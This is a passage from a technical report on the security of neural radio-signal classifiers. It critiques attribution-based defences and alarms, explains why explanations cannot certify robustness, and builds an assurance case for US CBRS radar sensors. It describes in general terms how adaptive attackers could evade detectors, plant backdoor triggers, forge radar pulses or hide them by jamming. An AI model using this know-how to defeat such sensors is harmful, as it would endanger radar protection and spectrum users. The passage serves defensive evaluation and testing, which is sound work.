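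The BIM and PGD attacks were weaker than their labels suggest. Ten BIM steps of 0.004 can move a value by at most 0.04, even when the limit is 0.1. PGD took ten steps of only 0.001 after a random start of up to 0.03, so the gradient steps could contribute at most 0.01 of a possible 0.04 total movement. The paper doesn't give a PSR, so it's hard to compare any of these attacks with those in other studies.

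The defence outperformed the same fine-tuning without deletion, which is good evidence that deleting samples helped. But the experiment doesn't show that the attributions chose the right samples, because it had no control that deleted the same number of positions at random. The defence also deletes the same positions from every signal. Since a recording can start at any moment, position 17 doesn't correspond to a particular part of the signal, and a negative attribution total there probably reflects how this network weights its inputs.

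The paper also argues for the Shapley values on the grounds that they fell as the attack grew stronger and that their pattern matched the classifier's errors. But Shapley values add up to the difference between the score and its baseline, so when an attack lowers the score of the correct label, their total has to fall whether or not the individual values identify the harmful samples.

SHAP-AFT was not tested against an adaptive attacker, as the paper reports no attack computed through the detector and the fine-tuned classifier together. An attacker who knew the deleted positions could put all the perturbation's power into the remaining positions, and one who knew the detector could lower its alarm score while raising the classifier's loss. The defence also assumes that the attacker treats labelled and unlabelled signals alike. An attacker who recognised the labelled transmissions could leave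 them unperturbed, or perturb them differently so that the receiver deleted useful samples. A spectrum monitor listening to unknown radios would have no labelled transmissions.

### Explanations as an alarm

An operator might also monitor the attributions, since an attack that changes which input features a classifier relies on may change them detectably. Bhusal and colleagues tested this with PGD attacks on two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (objects and animals). They computed gradient attributions for each image, measured the spread of the values, and flagged the image when the spread crossed a threshold.

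| Images | Measure of spread | Alarms that were correct | Attacked images detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Interquartile range | 99.4% | 93.6% |
| MNIST | Median absolute deviation | 82.9% | 82.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Interquartile range | 90.1% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median absolute deviation | 99.6% | 93.5% |

The results depended heavily on the dataset, the measure and the explanation method. The measure that worked better on one dataset worked worse on the other. On MNIST, a high median absolute deviation indicated an attack, while on CIFAR-10 a low one did. Integrated gradients, the most faithful method in the same study, did not separate attacked images from clean ones. According to Bhusal and colleagues, the detection approach also fails on large images and can't detect Carlini-Wagner attacks with mixed confidence.

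Bhusal and colleagues interviewed two experts, one of whom warned that an adaptive attack could shape the distribution of attributions. The attacker could add the alarm's measure to the loss, as with the statistical detectors of Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, but Bhusal and colleagues did not test this.

SHAP-AFT's detector is a radio example of an alarm, although its input is IQ samples rather than attributions. It identified about 97% of unattacked signals as clean and caught nearly all PGD attacks at medium and high strength, but it was less effective against Carlini-Wagner attacks. Its false-alarm rate of about 3% is high for continuous monitoring. If one signal in a thousand is under attack, the operator will get about 30 false alarms for each real one.

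Either kind of alarm can still catch careless attackers and unexpected faults. However, its measured detection rate applies only to attacks like those in the test, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence against an attack by someone who has studied the system.

### Why a sensible explanation can't rule out an attack

An attribution describes how a classifier treated one input, whereas robustness depends on how the classifier treats every input within a certain distance of that input, including ones where it behaves quite differently.

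A network with two inputs, a and b, is enough to show the gap. Suppose it gives the correct label whenever

m = a − 5·max(0, b − 0.1)

is positive, and the received signal has a = 0.3 and b = 0. The margin m is 0.3, so the label is correct. A slight change in b has no effect, so its saliency is zero. Its Shapley value is also zero if the replacement for a missing input is 0. Every explanation credits a alone. But raising b to 0.17 makes the margin negative, whereas an attacker who worked on a would have to lower it by 0.3. The input with no attribution is the easier one to attack.

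Similarly, a backdoor's hidden rule contributes nothing to the classifier's answer until the trigger appears, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of an ordinary signal need not show it.

An explanation can also change while the answer stays the same. Suppose a network's score is the larger of a and b, with a = 0.51 and b = 0.50. The gradient assigns all the credit to a. If an attacker raises b by 0.02, the score rises only to 0.52, but all the credit moves to b. Deep networks contain many such switching points. Bhusal and colleagues report that an attacker can steer an explanation towards a chosen result, and cite three 2019 studies on this kind of fragility, by Ghorbani and colleagues, Dombrowski and colleagues, and Heo and colleagues. Heo and colleagues manipulated the model instead of the input. A dishonest supplier could likewise adjust a classifier to produce reassuring explanations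 before selling it.

An attack can also change a classifier's answer without changing its saliency map. In a linear classifier with two labels, whose scores are w·x and −w·x, the saliency of each input value is the size of its weight in w, whatever the signal or label, so the map stays the same when an attack reverses the answer. Bhusal and colleagues note that many attribution methods produce similar maps whatever class the network predicts. They showed two experts the maps of a bird image before and after an attack changed its predicted label to "cat". One expert saw little difference, while the other saw the highlighted pixels scatter.

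These experiments used images, and there seems to be no published attempt to manipulate an explanation of a modulation classifier. The two-input examples apply to any network that contains the same operations, so radio offers no obvious protection. The channel might still limit an attacker in practice, because it would disturb a perturbation that has to control both the label and the explanation.

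Radio researchers have tested how attackers can use explanations. Salmi and Bogucka used attributions to place a backdoor trigger, and Wen and colleagues used Grad-CAM to choose when to perturb a signal. Bhusal and colleagues add that gradient-based explanations can help a black-box attacker estimate gradients and even reconstruct the model. An operator who publishes explanations to build trust may therefore give attackers some of the information they lack.

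### Explanations with a proof attached

The best reply to these objections is that an explanation doesn't have to be a heuristic score. VeriX, a system that Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, built for image networks, divides an input into values that matter and values that provably don't. It calls a formal verifier repeatedly:

1. Start with an empty list of irrelevant values.
2. Take the next input value. Ask the verifier whether the label can change if this value and all those on the list vary by up to ε, while every other value stays fixed.
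3. If the verifier proves that it can't, add the value to the list.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, put the value in the explanation and keep the counterexample.
5. Continue until every value has been checked.

VeriX guarantees that as long as the values in its explanation stay fixed, changing the others by up to ε cannot alter the label. If the verifier is complete, the explanation also contains no unnecessary values, because each one has a counterexample, a nearby input with a different label. These counterexamples are working attacks, so VeriX is useful for finding faults.

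In the two-input example with ε = 0.2, VeriX would find the weakness that saliency and Shapley values missed. It would prove that a alone can vary without changing the label, and find a counterexample when b varies too, so its explanation would be b.

The guarantee holds only "as long as the values in the explanation stay fixed", but a jammer has no reason to leave those samples alone, and receiver noise changes every sample anyway. The guarantee would cover only the few attackers who can disturb nothing but the irrelevant samples, such as a jammer whose short pulses always fall in the same harmless part of the recording.

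Wu and colleagues point out that if no change of up to ε anywhere in the signal can alter the label, every value is irrelevant and the explanation is empty. VeriX proves full robustness for a signal only in this case, and the proof is then an ordinary robustness certificate. Like any such certificate, it covers one signal and one range of changes, and the label may still be wrong.

In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute proven bounds for a different kind of explanation, Shapley values. Their algorithm splits the possible combinations of inputs into groups and uses a verifier to bound how much a given input can contribute within each group. It multiplies each bound by the group's weight in the Shapley formula and adds the results to get lower and upper limits on the exact value. Further splitting tightens the limits until they meet. This removes doubt about whether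 a SHAP program has estimated the values well, but it proves nothing about robustness. In the two-input example, it would confirm that b's Shapley value is exactly zero.

### Could VeriX handle IQ samples?

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX only on images. VeriX needs a verifier call for each input, so the computation grows with the number of inputs. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) confirms that VeriX's running time rises steeply with input size, and presents another kind of verified explanation that needs only one call.

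VeriX took an average of 4,957 seconds, or about 6 seconds per pixel, to explain a small convolutional network's prediction for a 784-pixel image. If each IQ value took as long, a recording of 128 samples (256 values) would take about 27 minutes and one of 1,024 samples (2,048 values) about 3.6 hours. That is fast enough to audit a few signals in a laboratory but far too slow for a receiver that has milliseconds to respond.

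Network size is a bigger obstacle. The network in that test had two convolutional layers with four filters each and a hidden layer of 20 units, making it far smaller than the classifiers that lead the radio benchmarks. For a network with about 51,000 ReLUs, Wu and colleagues switched to a faster, incomplete verifier and needed about half an hour per image. VeriX has to include in the explanation every value that such a verifier leaves undecided. On a smaller network, this increased the average explanation from 181 pixels to 331.

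Later research has reduced the computing time. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) describes a version of VeriX that produces smaller explanations faster, and uses them to detect misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuse work from earlier verifier calls and sort the input features into those the verifier proves harmless, those with a counterexample, and those it can't decide. For a digit-recognition network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the standard method highlighted much of the image, but only a small part of it had counterexamples. De Palma and colleagues caution that explanations with nothing superfluous are hard to compute beyond small networks.

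Treating each symbol of a radio signal as one input would reduce the number of calls to the verifier. A 128-sample recording with 8 samples per symbol would need only 16 calls, but each call would let at least 16 values vary together, which gives the verifier more possibilities to exclude. Explaining the answer in terms of channel effects might be more promising. Le and colleagues encoded a phase error as the first layer of their network, and VeriX could in principle treat phase, gain and similar effects as its inputs. Its explanation would then be a set of effects that can change the label, which an engineer could understand more easily than a list of samples.

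The usefulness of the result would depend on ε. If the signal has unit power, a PSR of −20 dB allows every I and Q value to change by about 0.07. Wen and colleagues changed more than 90% of a ResNet's labels at that PSR, so VeriX would seldom return an empty explanation for an ordinary classifier. With a much smaller ε, it would often return an empty explanation, but the proof would cover only weak attacks.

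### What each explanation can support

Developers should use explanations to decide what to test, and count the test results as the security evidence. Only a robustness proof can rule out a whole class of perturbations, and an explanation doesn't extend what the proof covers.

| Kind of explanation | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution for one signal | A suspicion about what the classifier relies on, to confirm by experiment | That inputs with low scores are safe to ignore |
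| Perturbation plotted on the symbols, as in *SafeAMC* | That a change too weak to alter the modulation still alters the label | That no other perturbation would succeed |
| Concept estimates | Which named property the classifier got wrong | That an attacker can't change the estimates |
| Alarm based on attributions | Detection of attacks similar to those used to set the threshold | Detection of an attacker who knows about the alarm |
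| Repair guided by attributions, as in SHAP-AFT | Better accuracy against a known attack, given labelled examples of it | Protection against an attack designed for the repaired system |
| Bounds on Shapley values, as in *Verified SHAP* | That the scores are accurate for the chosen reference signals | Anything about robustness |
| VeriX explanation that lists some values | That changes of up to ε elsewhere can't alter this signal's label | Robustness when the listed values change too |
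| Empty VeriX explanation | That no change of up to ε in any values can alter this signal's label | That the label is correct, or that other signals are robust |

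## What would a radio deployment have to show before relying on a classifier?

An operator who lets a classifier decide which radios may transmit needs to know how often and under what interference it will be wrong, and what will happen when it is. An assurance case is a structured argument that covers these questions. It contains a claim about the system in a stated environment, the evidence for that claim, and the conditions that would void the claim.

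A deployment should make its case for the whole system, not just the classifier. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni et al., 2026) treats robustness as a property of a model, safety as a property of the deployed system, and governance as the rules an organisation enforces for both. For a sensor that recognises radar so that other radios can move out of its way, robustness means still recognising the radar under attack, and safety means the channel is clear when the radar needs it. A robust classifier doesn't help if its report never arrives, and a system with a fragile classifier can still be safe if it has a good fallback.

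Such sensors exist in the US 3.5 GHz band, where regulators have published both the rules and the test procedures.

### A sensor that clears a channel

The Citizens Broadband Radio Service (CBRS) lets commercial networks share the frequencies from 3550 to 3700 MHz with naval radar and other established users. Private companies run coastal sensor networks, each called an Environmental Sensing Capability (ESC), to detect the radar. When a sensor reports radar, an automated coordinator called a Spectrum Access System (SAS) moves the affected base stations to another frequency or suspends them.

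The sensor has 60 seconds to recognise the radar. The federal rules, in eCFR's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015, updated to June 2026), then give the coordinator 300 seconds from the sensor's report to respond. WInnForum (2025), the industry group behind the band's technical standards, therefore puts the total delay at up to six minutes.

Recognising a radar is partly a modulation problem, because some radars send plain pulses and others sweep the frequency within each pulse (a chirp). When a sensor misses a radar, base stations keep transmitting over it, and a false detection interrupts service needlessly. Attackers could want either outcome, so the assurance case has to cover both hidden and forged radars.

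### What the certification tests covered

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial spectrum, certifies the sensors. It relies on laboratory tests by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages federal use of spectrum. Certification requires two sets of procedures (NTIA, 2017).

The main set appears in *Procedures for Laboratory Testing of Environmental Sensing Capability Sensor Devices* (Sanders, Carroll and colleagues, 2017). Engineers feed simulated radar bursts into the sensor at a peak power of −89 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt), measured in a 1 MHz bandwidth. The sensor must detect the radar with 99% probability. The bursts come from five waveform families, and a program picks each burst's parameters at random within its family's limits. One family resembles an existing shipborne radar, with pulses of 0.5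 to 2.5 microseconds, 900 to 1,100 pulses per second and 15 to 40 pulses per burst. The other four simulate radars that might appear later, including chirps up to 100 MHz wide. Engineers run a nominal minimum of 100 trials per waveform.

Engineers then repeat the tests with Gaussian noise at an average of −109 dBm per MHz, 20 dB below the peak of the radar pulses. Sanders and colleagues chose Gaussian noise because every laboratory can reproduce it, and they argue that it can count as the worst case for interference because it is uncorrelated with any signal structure. This argument doesn't extend to deliberate interference, since Flowers and colleagues needed 8 dB more noise to match the effect of a single-step attack on a modulation classifier. Passing with noise at a PSR of −20 dB is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a signal of the same power designed to cause errors.

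The additional procedures, in Sanders, Sole and colleagues (2018), in *Further Procedures for Laboratory Testing of Environmental Sensing Capability Sensor Devices*, include three checks on difficult conditions:

- Twenty-five trials use very strong pulses, like those from a ship 10 km offshore, to see whether they overload the sensor.
- Another 25 overlay the radar pulses with stray emissions from a second radar in a neighbouring band. Sanders and colleagues call this problem "unbounded", because the two sets of pulses can overlap in endless ways, and say that the laboratory version replicates it only weakly.
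- Engineers raise the noise by 20 dB for 15 minutes and record whether the sensor reports a problem. This check has no pass mark. The manufacturers had already said that they couldn't guarantee detection in noise above the agreed level.

The noise check comes closest to a jamming test. Neither set of procedures lists a test with forged radar pulses, an adversarial perturbation or any other deliberate deception. The main performance criteria also include no limit on false alarms, the kind of error a forger causes.

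Applicants could get the program that generates the test waveforms and try their sensors in the laboratory for up to a week before certification. This makes sense for developing equipment, but if a manufacturer trained a neural network on signals from that program, the certification test would measure the network's accuracy on the kind of signals it was trained on.

NTIA's laboratory ran the tests, and the FCC certified the sensors in late April 2019, according to Critical Comms' *Tests completed on CBRS spectrum sharing model*. Converge Digest names CommScope, Federated Wireless and Google as the first companies with approved systems. The test results support a claim about ordinary conditions. They provide little evidence about neural networks in particular, because the procedures let manufacturers choose the detection method without disclosing it.

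The FCC's security rules focus on data links. They require secure communication between a sensor and the coordinator, and they prohibit unauthorised changes to the coordinator's data. But a secure link will still carry a report triggered by a forged pulse. The rules also require sensors to detect federal signals accurately by approved methods, and they let the FCC add conditions to an approval, so the FCC could probably require deception tests without a new rule.

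### Writing down the claim

The table sets out an assurance case for a hypothetical coastal sensor that uses a neural classifier. The time limits and noise level come from CBRS, while the attacker and the radar's power are assumptions.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a radar from one of the five tested families arrives with a peak power of at least −75 dBm in 1 MHz, the sensor reports it within 60 seconds at least 99% of the time, and the base stations clear the channel within another 300 seconds |
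| Environment | One named site, receiver, antenna and software version, with background noise of at most −109 dBm per MHz |
| Attacker | One transmitter of up to 20 dBm (100 milliwatts), at least 1 km from the sensor. Its operator knows the classifier and its defences but can't enter the site or alter the training data |
| Evidence | Detection trials with and without attacks, attacks designed for this sensor, records of where the training data came from, and tests of the fallback and the link to the coordinator |
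| Conditions that void the case | A retrained or compressed network, a different receiver or antenna, noise above the limit, a stronger or closer attacker, a radar outside the tested families, or a failed routine check |

Each entry limits what the operator can conclude. For example, one entry assumes that the training data introduced no backdoors, so the operator needs separate evidence of this, such as control over the recordings and labels. Encryption between sensor and coordinator supports the last step of the claim but does not affect whether the label is correct.

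The operator also needs a claim about false reports, for example that an attacker outside the fence can't make the sensor falsely report a radar more than once a month. This claim is harder to support because robustness to perturbations doesn't prevent spoofing. The same attacker could transmit pulses from almost 2 km away that reach the sensor at the certification threshold of −89 dBm.

### How strong an attack must the sensor withstand?

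A link budget adds up the gains and losses between a transmitter and a receiver, and so turns the assumed attacker into a PSR. In free space, the loss in decibels is

L = 32.4 + 20·log₁₀(f) + 20·log₁₀(d)

with the frequency f in MHz and the distance d in kilometres. At 3,500 MHz and 1 km, the loss is about 103 dB. If both antennas are isotropic, meaning that they favour no direction, a 20 dBm transmitter arrives at 20 − 103 = −83 dBm. Against a radar at −75 dBm, that is a PSR of −8 dB.

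| Distance of attacker | Attacker's power at the sensor | PSR against a radar at −75 dBm | PSR against a radar at −89 dBm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | −63 dBm | +12 dB | +26 dB |
| 1 km | −83 dBm | −8 dB | +6 dB |
| 10 km | −103 dBm | −28 dB | −14 dB |

The last column shows why the example's claim starts at −75 dBm. A radar at the certification threshold is 14 dB weaker, so a signal from an attacker 1 km away would arrive with four times the radar's peak power. At that level, plain noise might hide the radar without a carefully designed perturbation.

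An operator can also use the calculation to find how far away an attacker must be kept, given the PSR that the sensor has been shown to tolerate. If tests support a PSR of −20 dB against a radar at −75 dBm, the 20 dBm transmitter must be at least about 4 km away. If the operator relies on a robustness certificate at −43 dB, like the one calculated earlier for smoothing, the minimum distance is about 54 km. Few operators can keep a transmitter the size of a Wi-Fi router out of an area that large.

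The PSR can be higher than the free-space estimate. An attacker with a directional antenna might gain 10 dB, and a reflection from the sea that arrives in phase with the direct signal can add up to 6 dB. Together they would raise the PSR from −8 to +8 dB. Hills and buildings reduce the PSR, but an attacker can choose a spot with a clear view. A sensor antenna that favours the sea will also weaken the signal from an attacker on land.

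For radar, the case also has to specify whether power is peak or average. The existing shipborne radar sends pulses of about 0.9 microseconds roughly a thousand times a second, so it transmits 0.09% of the time. Its average power over a burst is 30 dB below its peak. For a continuous perturbation, a PSR of −8 dB by peak power is therefore the same as +22 dB by average power. A test report that gives only "−8 dB" could greatly overstate or understate the classifier's robustness. A wide chirp needs its own calculation, because a 1 MHz measurement captures only part of it.

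Published results don't support the classifier's part of the claim at −8 dB. PGD defeated the tested vision transformers almost every time at −10 dB, and the certificates cover only perturbations far below that level. Those networks classified communication signals. A radar classifier with fewer labels might do better, but the operator would have to demonstrate that or show that the channel clears even when the label is wrong.

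### What a run without failures can establish

If a sensor fails with probability q in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 1%, this chance drops below 5% at n = 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495. A run of 299 trials with no failures therefore supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence. One failure raises the number of trials needed to 473, and two raise it to 628. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials with no failures.

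The CBRS procedures use a looser criterion, a detection rate of 99% with a standard error of 1%. The standard error is the typical random error in a measured rate. For a detection rate p measured over n trials, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so reaching 1% at p = 0.99 takes 99 trials. A sensor that detects 99 of 100 bursts meets this criterion, but at 95% confidence its true failure rate could still be as high as 4.7%. Even detecting all 100 would only show, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 3%.

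In ordinary conditions, a weak detector can still be reliable if it gets repeated chances. For interim approval, the CBRS procedures offered a simpler test that imitated a rotating radar and gave the sensor between 9 and 12 bursts in each 60-second trial. If the sensor needs to detect only one of nine bursts, and detects each independently, a 40% chance per burst is enough for 99% overall. An attacker can remove this advantage, because a perturbation that hides one burst will probably hide the next if the radar and the classifier haven't changed. Nine bursts would then give the sensor little more chance of detecting the radar than one.

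Laboratory results can also fail to be independent. If the tester records 299 bursts over ten radio paths, and all the bursts on a path tend to succeed or fail together, the experiment is more like ten trials than 299. Ten successes in ten trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 26%. Testers should therefore vary anything that could affect several results at once, including the site, the receiver unit, the day and the random starting point of the attack.

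More importantly, the confidence level applies only to the mix of conditions the tester sampled. Random sampling works for weather or radar settings because nobody selects them to defeat the sensor, but an attacker looks for conditions the tester left out. If a sensor has no failures in 299 trials with FGSM, its failure rate under FGSM in those conditions is probably below 1%, but its failure rate under PGD could be 100%.

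Testers can reduce this problem by reporting results for each combination of waveform family, attack and power level instead of averaging over them. Five waveform families, ten attacks and three power levels give 150 combinations, which require 44,850 trials at 299 per combination. At five seconds per burst, the testing takes about 62 hours, which would fit within the 80 working hours that the CBRS procedures allow for certification. If each trial lasts a minute, the testing takes about 750 hours.

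With so many combinations, some will pass by luck. If the true failure rate were exactly 1% in all 150, we would expect seven or eight to finish without a failure. For 95% confidence in all the limits together, a simple correction raises the number of trials to 797 per combination. Even then, the search for attacks matters more than the number of trials, because one reliable attack within the stated power and distance disproves the claim, however many trials the sensor passed against weaker ones.

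### Testing the real receiver

A hardware-in-the-loop test feeds generated or recorded signals to the actual receiver, so it tests the filters, converter and software too. Sanders and colleagues prefer to inject signals by cable in the CBRS tests, because that removes the uncertainty of radio propagation and makes power easy to calibrate. Sensors with built-in antennas need a radiated test instead.

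Running an attack test over a cable also favours the attacker, because it in effect gives them direct access. A sensor that withstands a perturbation in this test should withstand it more easily after a real channel has distorted it. If the sensor fails, it may still be safe in practice, but the operator then has to argue that the channel would protect it, and the attacker may be able to measure that channel.

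Tests over a cable can't reproduce everything that makes a signal hard to recognise. Wong and colleagues argue that developers need to evaluate classifiers on signals captured over the air before deployment. They add that what a network learns through a high-quality receiver transfers better to another high-quality receiver than to a cheaper one. The operator should therefore test the classifier with the model of receiver it will install. *3.5 GHz ESC Sensor Test Apparatus Using Field-Measured Waveforms*, by Caromi, Mink and colleagues, describes a laboratory rig that could supply more realistic radar signals than a generator alone.

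A full test of the example sensor could proceed in this order:

1. Confirm that it detects recorded and generated radars with no attack.
2. Add Gaussian noise at the PSR that the case has to cover, to learn how much damage power alone does.
3. Replace the noise with perturbations computed through the whole receiver, including its filter, the compressed network and any rule for rejecting signals.
4. Remove the radar and send replayed and forged pulses, counting the false reports.
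5. Transmit the most successful signals over the air from a separate radio at the assumed distance.
6. Check at each stage that the coordinator receives the report and the base stations stop.

The sixth step can reveal faults that a classifier's accuracy does not measure. For example, a sensor might label every burst correctly but take 70 seconds to do so under heavy interference.

### Signals the classifier has never met

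The operator doesn't control which radars will appear. Sanders and colleagues point out that federal radars have to meet general emission criteria but can otherwise be designed freely. If a new radar falls outside the test parameters, NTIA will change the tests, and manufacturers' equipment will have to detect it after reasonable notice. Until then, a classifier with a fixed list of labels might label the new radar "noise" or "base station".

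A developer can estimate this risk by training the classifier without one of the five waveform families and testing it on that family. Repeating this for each family shows how often the classifier still labels an unfamiliar radar "radar" or responds "unknown". The result is only a rough guide, because a future radar may differ from all five families more than they differ from one another.

Wong and colleagues describe another approach, in which a network learns what the local spectrum normally looks like and flags departures from it. The network needs no list of future radars, but it must be trained on a period of normal activity, and an attacker who transmits during that period could make their own signal seem ordinary.

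For a sensor that protects radar, the cautious response to an unknown signal is to clear the channel. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a sensor that makes one decision per minute in each of ten channels, or 14,400 a day, would clear a channel by mistake about 14 times a day. An operator under commercial pressure would be tempted to raise the threshold, which would make the sensor miss more radars. The assurance case should therefore fix the threshold and state the false-alarm and missed-radar rates at that setting.

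### Monitoring for missed radars

An operator soon hears about false alarms because customers lose service, but its own records don't show when a radar was missed. The operator also can't simply compare its reports with ships' logs, because the CBRS rules forbid sensors to connect to military databases or to store more information about the movements of federal systems than the service needs.

One remedy is to inject a known radar burst into each deployed sensor at random times and check whether the sensor reports it. At one burst an hour, 299 trials take about 12 and a half days. If the sensor reports every burst, the operator has fresh evidence that it misses fewer than 1% of bursts with those waveforms when it isn't under attack. Bursts injected after the antenna can't reveal a damaged antenna, so some should come from a nearby transmitter. The coordinator also has to know which reports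 come from tests.

Other measurements can warn of an attack or a change in the environment. Background noise above −109 dBm per MHz puts the sensor outside its tested conditions, whatever the cause. Two sensors with overlapping coverage should usually agree about a strong radar, so repeated disagreement deserves investigation. So does a sudden increase in unknown signals. A careful attacker could keep all of these measurements within their usual range, so normal readings don't rule out an attack.

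Independent measurements help, because an operator has a commercial interest in finding few problems. NASCTN, a US test network for spectrum and communications, has drafted a plan to measure how well CBRS sharing between commercial and military users works and how the spectrum changes over time. *CBRS Sharing Ecosystem Assessment (SEA)* (Sanders, Romaniello and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme's sensor data, which comes from processed IQ samples. Such data could show when the signals at a site have drifted from those used in certification.

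### Retesting after a change

The FCC approves particular deployments as well as types of equipment. In an August 2026 notice, *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Announce the Approval*, the agency approved sensors covering ten protection areas in Alaska. The approval applies only to the locations, configuration and coverage that the operator, Key Bridge Wireless, had filed, and the company must submit an update if any of the deployment's parameters change.

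The notice doesn't specify whether new neural-network parameters would count as such a change. In an assurance case, new parameters should count, and so should a compressed version of the network. A new amplifier or filter also counts, because it changes the input even if the network stays the same.

After a change to the neural network, its preprocessing, its thresholds or the receiver, the operator should first rerun the old attacks to check whether earlier weaknesses have returned. The operator also has to compute new attacks on the updated version, because the old ones may transfer poorly to it and make the update look like an improvement.

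Fully testing an urgent repair before installing it could leave a known weakness in place for weeks. The operator could instead run a shorter test, install the repair at a few sites, and rely more on the fallback until the full results are available. The operator should also keep the previous version available in case the new one fails.

### Fallbacks that limit the harm

CBRS already requires a sensor to activate protection automatically when it can't accurately determine whether a federal user is active, according to FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver of Citizens Broadband Radio* (2026). This gives radar priority even when the sensor hasn't recognised it.

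This rule limits the harm only if the sensor reports high uncertainty. Loud jamming will probably trigger it, but a successful adversarial perturbation may leave the classifier with high confidence in the wrong label. Attackers can also easily use the rule to shut down commercial service, since they only need to raise the sensor's uncertainty. Improving the classifier alone can't remove this trade-off. The operator has to decide which error is worse, and for naval radar the FCC has chosen to protect the radar.

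The fallback can disconnect users, and the FCC sometimes suspends it. When a hurricane approached Hawaii in September 2026, Federated Wireless warned that power cuts at its sensors would activate protection and could disconnect about 500 base stations on which thousands of customers relied. The FCC let the company treat four protection areas as inactive while their sensors were offline, until 18 September at the latest. It cited 18 similar orders since September 2022. The waiver covers only power and data connection failures, so a jammed sensor would not qualify. The company must also restore protection immediately if the FCC, NTIA or the Department of War asks. An assurance case that relies on "activate when in doubt" should list such waivers among the conditions that void it.

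As a fallback against the network's confident mistakes, a simple pulse detector could report a radar whenever short pulses exceeded a set power, whatever label the network gave them. A perturbation designed to change the label adds a signal to the radar's pulses. To push the pulses below the threshold, an attacker would have to cancel them by matching their timing, amplitude and phase at the sensor. A continuous jammer could still hide the pulses by raising the background noise, so the sensor would also need an alarm for excess noise.

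The pulse detector would also respond to short bursts from other equipment, which the neural classifier was probably there to tell apart from radar. If the detector can overrule the classifier, many of the false alarms will return. The operator could limit them by letting the detector act only on strong pulses, where a missed detection would harm the radar most. The operator would then need evidence that radars with weaker received pulses can tolerate a missed report.

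A second sensor at another site helps if the two don't miss the same radars. If each independently misses 5% of radars, only 0.25% escape both. But if both run the same network, an attacker who can reach both may defeat them with one perturbation. Using different sites, receivers and detection methods makes this harder, and a test should attack both sensors at once to measure by how much.

The most direct fallback is to have the radar's owner report when it is in use. According to WInnForum, land-based radars and some other government users already announce their activity through a web portal, which the coordinator reads at least every two minutes. Light Reading's *Sharing is hard* describes how Google has urged the government to extend such reporting to the whole band. Google's main complaint was that sensors need protection from interference, which keeps commercial users off the band near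 each site. Federated Wireless, the other sensor operator in that debate, disagreed. An authenticated report would make attacks on a classifier largely irrelevant, but the navy would have to disclose when and roughly where it was using its radar.

### What standards and laws ask for

Four documents often discussed in AI security set no PSR or failure rate for a modulation classifier. Two are voluntary, and the other two are European laws that apply depending on where and why someone uses the equipment.

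The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest major edition of its adversarial machine learning taxonomy in March 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and its main categories for predictive systems are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. It offers terminology and guidance but imposes no duties. A radio operator can use it to check that an assurance case doesn't define the attacker too narrowly, but has to add radio concepts such as distance, timing and channel knowledge.

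ETSI, a European standards body, issued baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in 2025, and later as a European Standard, EN 304 223. They apply to deployed systems that use deep neural networks, including neural modulation classifiers. Developers should analyse threats, protect and document training data, test security before release and monitor the system afterwards. They should also treat each major update as a new version and retest it. These requirements match much of the example's assurance case. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, and the standard doesn't specify radio attacks or pass marks, so the developer chooses them.

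Since 1 August 2025, the EU's Radio Equipment Directive has required that radio equipment able to communicate over the internet not harm networks or misuse their resources. An internet-connected spectrum sensor sold in the EU would probably have to meet this requirement, if it counts as radio equipment under the directive. Equipment used exclusively for defence, public security or state security is exempt. The associated EN 18031 standards cover matters such as access control, secure updates and secure communication, so a sensor could satisfy them and still misclassify a perturbed radar pulse.

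The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring tests like those in the example, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, and lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks developers must address where appropriate. Other articles require risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats modulation classifiers as high-risk only in some uses. A classifier would most likely qualify as a safety component, either in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or of a product that needs assessment by an outside body under a listed EU law, such as the Radio Equipment Directive. Whether it qualifies depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do and what its failure would endanger. A classifier that helps protect air-traffic communications might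 qualify, but one that collects statistics on spectrum use probably would not.

The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so much of electronic warfare and signals intelligence falls outside it. The exclusion is less clear for a civilian company's sensor that protects a naval radar, because the company also uses the sensor to run a commercial service. A CBRS sensor sold and used only in the United States has to meet the FCC's rules but neither European law.
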